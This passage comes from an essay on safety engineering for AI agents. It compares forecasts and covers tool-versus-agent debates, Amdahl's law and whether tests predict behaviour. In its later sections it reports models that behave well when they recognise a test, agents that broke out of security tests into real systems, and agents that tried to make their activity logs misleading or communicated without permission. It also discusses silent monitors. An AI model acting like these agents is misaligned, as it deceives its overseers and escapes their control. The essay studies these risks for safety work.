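Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people have looked for a middle ground between these two forecasts, but warn that mixing the two worldviews risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They suggest that their own view may already be the moderate one. Engineers can still plan for the middle case without a theory of what comes afterwards. In that case, agents do a great deal of skilled work, surpass people at some tasks and fail unpredictably at others.

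The 2026 Singapore Consensus is the closest thing to a shared programme for it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up this list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society. The document does not commit them to a forecast. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, an identity that others can trace, and records that auditors can check. Its developers should validate it before release, harden it against attack, and make sure it stays stable alongside other agents. While it runs, people should be able to monitor it, interrupt it, understand what it is doing and overrule it. Some of these principles are well established, but those that concern groups of agents still need basic research.

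Bengio and colleagues include system safety assessment among the research priorities. They describe it as the study of how technical parts interact with an organisation's processes and incentives, including whether a critical system keeps working when a person makes a mistake or a component fails. They note that such audits are uncommon in AI. The 2026 edition also gives societal resilience its own chapter, because the past year's incidents showed that prevention was not enough. This change brings the document closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position on resilience, though it also has a section on assessing loss of control.

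Lu and Bengio propose an arrangement that combines work on the model with work on the system. An agent proposes an action, and a separate model that has no goals predicts the consequences. Ordinary software then compares the prediction with limits set by people, and allows the action, refers it to a person or switches to a fallback. Once engineers have assured the whole arrangement, it can become a component of a larger system, which also needs assurance.

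### Building only tools

Another proposal is to avoid building agents at all. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that a charity working to make superintelligent AI friendly had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, and he expected that most advanced AI could run as a tool. The sepsis alert is a tool in his sense, but it would become an agent if it ordered the antibiotics.

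The physicist Anthony Aguirre develops the idea into a policy in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. The chapter advises that systems combining any two of autonomy, generality and high capability need careful management, and that no system should combine all three. Much of the benefit could come from systems that people can monitor, built from narrower AI components and ordinary software. For systems that do act autonomously, Aguirre wants a guarantee that states a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as in a safety case. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide that reason.

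Aguirre, like Narayanan and Kapoor, wants AI to remain a tool, but he thinks this requires limits on computing power and on what developers may publish. He accepts that these limits would delay some cures for disease.

The writer Gwern Branwen doubts that such restraint can last. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes an economic argument based on Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets, then:

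Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a job takes nine hours, plus one hour for a person to check the result. If an AI does the nine hours' work ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours, and checking takes up more than half of that. Halving the checking time would save 5 per cent of the total time without the AI, but 26 per cent with it. A company therefore gains more by checking less as the AI gets better.

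Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent because they can choose which data to learn from and which calculations to make. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can perform at least as well as a tool, but this doesn't show that it is as safe. Much of the knowledge in today's language models also comes from predicting existing text, which requires no action.

Two related arguments conclude that AI tools tend to become agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that training a model to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. *Tools want to become agents* points out that an AI tool asked for the best plan may recommend putting itself to work, since it is one of its owner's most useful resources.

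Events so far support Gwern's prediction. Bengio and colleagues report a sharp rise in the use of agents in 2025, which continued into 2026, although doubts about reliability and security are holding adoption back. Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer could still be right even though companies have chosen to build agents.

| View | First task for engineers | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
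| AI stays under human direction | Downstream defences, limited permissions, resilience | People can keep power away from capable AI |
| General agents work alongside people | Guards, fallbacks and oversight around agents that sometimes fail | Somebody or something can recognise the failures |
| Superintelligence arrives soon | Alignment, with strong assurance before deployment | Tests or proofs can show that a model is aligned |
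| Only tools should exist | Separating autonomy, generality and high capability | Competitors accept the same limits |

Most of this work is compatible. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps 75 per cent allies, and both sides support transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree most about how widely powerful AI should be available. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open models, which spread expertise and avoid dependence on a few companies, but they acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. The AI Futures Project does not want to ban open models. It expects the largest companies to reach a dangerous level of capability first, and it favours treaties and rules that would slow those companies down.

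### Evidence on adoption and ability

Early adoption figures fit the slow forecast best. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Use has grown since, and Bengio and colleagues reported in July 2026 that revenue from the most capable models had risen by more than 400 per cent in a year. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan recount that in May 2026 Thompson could still point to average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures describe a whole economy, but a self-improvement loop would need only a few AI companies.

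The evidence from software work is mixed. Bengio and colleagues describe a popular test that measures how reliably models complete programming tasks that take a professional seconds, minutes or hours. They add that agents are consistently less reliable at real work than such tests suggest. The middle forecast predicts such a gap, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on the gap closing, at least for research inside AI companies.

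Even rapid automation of AI research would not yet create a feedback loop. If agents could instantly do half of an AI company's research work and people still did the rest, Amdahl's law implies that the work would go twice as fast (1 ÷ 0.5 = 2). A much larger gain would require agents to take over the remaining work too, including the kinds they are worst at now.

The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person after only hours of playing against itself, so human ability is not a ceiling for AI in every task. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to outperform people by as much as it does in chess at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models surpassed experts with doctorates at helping to develop virology laboratory procedures, so AI can exceed expert ability in some practical fields too. A model that helps someone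 in a laboratory also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that people become more capable by using AI. The virology result most directly supports the middle forecast, because it concerns one kind of task rather than human abilities in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think teams of trained people with simple software are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. The AI Futures Project replies that the apparent limit has moved before. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of people who forecast better than anyone previously known, and the forecasting site Metaculus later found better ways to combine forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a fixed limit, since better data and training can improve both human and AI forecasts.

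A tie between AI and trained forecasters would fit either view, because both could be near the limit or AI could be passing people while still improving. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong on this point if AI systems clearly and repeatedly outperformed the best human teams.

### How engineering assumptions hold up as capability grows

Safety engineers who treat a model as a component usually assume that limits on its outputs also limit the harm it can do, as when the hospital's record system rejects any drug order from the alert. That assumption holds only if the software that enforces the limits has no flaw the model could exploit, and models are getting better at finding flaws. Bengio and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Lu and Bengio describe several incidents in 2026 in which agents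 went beyond the security tests they were taking and broke into real organisations' systems.

The same abilities can strengthen the limits. Models that can write long formal proofs could help engineers prove that a permission check has no gaps, as Aguirre hopes. But such a proof doesn't cover a person who follows bad advice. Google Maps only displays routes, yet Gwern notes that critics in many places accuse such apps of making driving there much worse because so many drivers follow the suggested routes.

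Engineers also assume that a guard can judge the work. This assumption holds best for mathematical proof. Narayanan and Kapoor note that engineers already use proofs to check that AI-written code meets its specification. The program that checks a proof can be far simpler than the model that finds it. People still have the much smaller job of confirming that the formal statement means what they think it means.

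Few other tasks have such a checker. No program can confirm that a treatment plan is right, so a hospital would have to rely on a doctor or a second model, which may make the same mistakes as the first. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, and that people may struggle to verify the overseeing AI. As agents improve, engineers have more reason to give them work whose output can be checked, such as code with a proof or a claim with a source.

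A third assumption is that tests predict behaviour in use. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on it when they argue that a system with dangerous habits would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. This is true of a clumsy system but less certain for a model that recognises tests, as some now do. Apollo Research concluded that the results of its tests on Claude 4.6 were not reliable evidence of alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

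Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 real uses. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 of them without a fault. If it recognised 90 per cent of the tests as tests and always behaved well in those, the chance would rise to 74 per cent. Adding more tests of the same kind would be an inefficient remedy, so testers also need tests that look like real use, and they need to keep monitoring the model after release.

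Lu and Bengio warn that a capable agent might notice a monitor and then change its behaviour or hide what it can do. They therefore propose a silent monitor that receives a copy of everything the agent does, through a channel the agent cannot influence, and reports separately to a person or an outside control. In one of the 2026 incidents, about 7 per cent of the OpenAI agents that investigators examined had tested, on a small scale, a way to make their activity records misleading. The incident happened under unusual test conditions and does not indicate when superintelligence might arrive. But it counts against the claim that control without alignment is not particularly hard, and it makes both better guards and alignment more urgent.

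Fallbacks often depend on a person who can take over. Gwern uses advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, to show how that person can become a liability. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they chose among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 people's mistakes increasingly decided the games. A doctor whose corrections to a model did more harm than good would be in the same position, and the hospital would find out only by recording the outcome of each correction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can't review everything. They point to nuclear reactors, where narrow automatic systems handle tasks that are too fast for people, while people stay in charge of the plant. That works when engineers know in advance which dangers need a fast response.

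Safety engineering has improved largely by learning from accidents, which takes time. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories should give engineers there enough time to learn. Elsewhere, warning signs have sometimes been available before anyone acted on them. Bengio and colleagues cite research on an online forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported the problem. They also judge that existing methods would probably have prevented some of the past year's incidents.

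AI companies have less time to respond to incidents. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 that agents under test were communicating without permission, but did not recognise the wider risk, and the tests continued until July. The response came too late even though the agents were not superintelligent. If agents also shorten the time between models, a company may replace a model before it finishes investigating an incident.

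### Whether safety analysis should cover hypothetical AI

Safety researchers disagree about how far ahead to look. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about the risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from inventions that do not exist, especially when these draw attention away from real systems. They class alignment, benchmarks and even filters and guardrails as technical fixes to components, and such fixes can push responsibility for safety onto front-line developers and users. In their view, people who treat AI as an alien technology ignore decades of research on why complex systems fail.

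The objection is reasonable when the scenarios are vague. A hazard analysis must specify who controls what and which feedback they receive, and nobody can specify this for a machine whose abilities are unknown. Attention is also limited, so a hospital board that spends its only meeting on AI discussing human extinction will not have time to discuss the nurses.

Other researchers have nevertheless applied system safety methods to loss of control, by analysing how an AI company directs the agents that write its code. The objection largely doesn't apply to that work, because such companies exist and the analysts can name the controllers. Engineers also routinely analyse things nobody has built yet, because a design is easiest to change at that stage. Bengio and colleagues treat system safety and loss of control as related topics. They judge that current AI is not capable enough to permanently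 escape human control, but report that researchers can now measure some of the abilities it would need, such as resisting shutdown.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a position between these two. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where they think more observation will not resolve the uncertainty.

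The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The Project also points out that in early March 2020 some commentators thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because the forecast rested on unproven assumptions. The pandemic shows that waiting for proof can leave no time to prepare, but it cannot show how seriously to take the next feared disaster, because many never happen.

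Möller and Hansson's definition of safety covers epistemic uncertainty as well as risk, and a speculative risk in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense is an example of such uncertainty. On that definition, if misalignment is speculative, that is a reason to investigate it, which Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend. This does not settle how much to spend on precautions in the meantime, but engineers can begin with those that are useful on every forecast, such as limiting an agent's permissions and making sure somebody has the authority to stop it.
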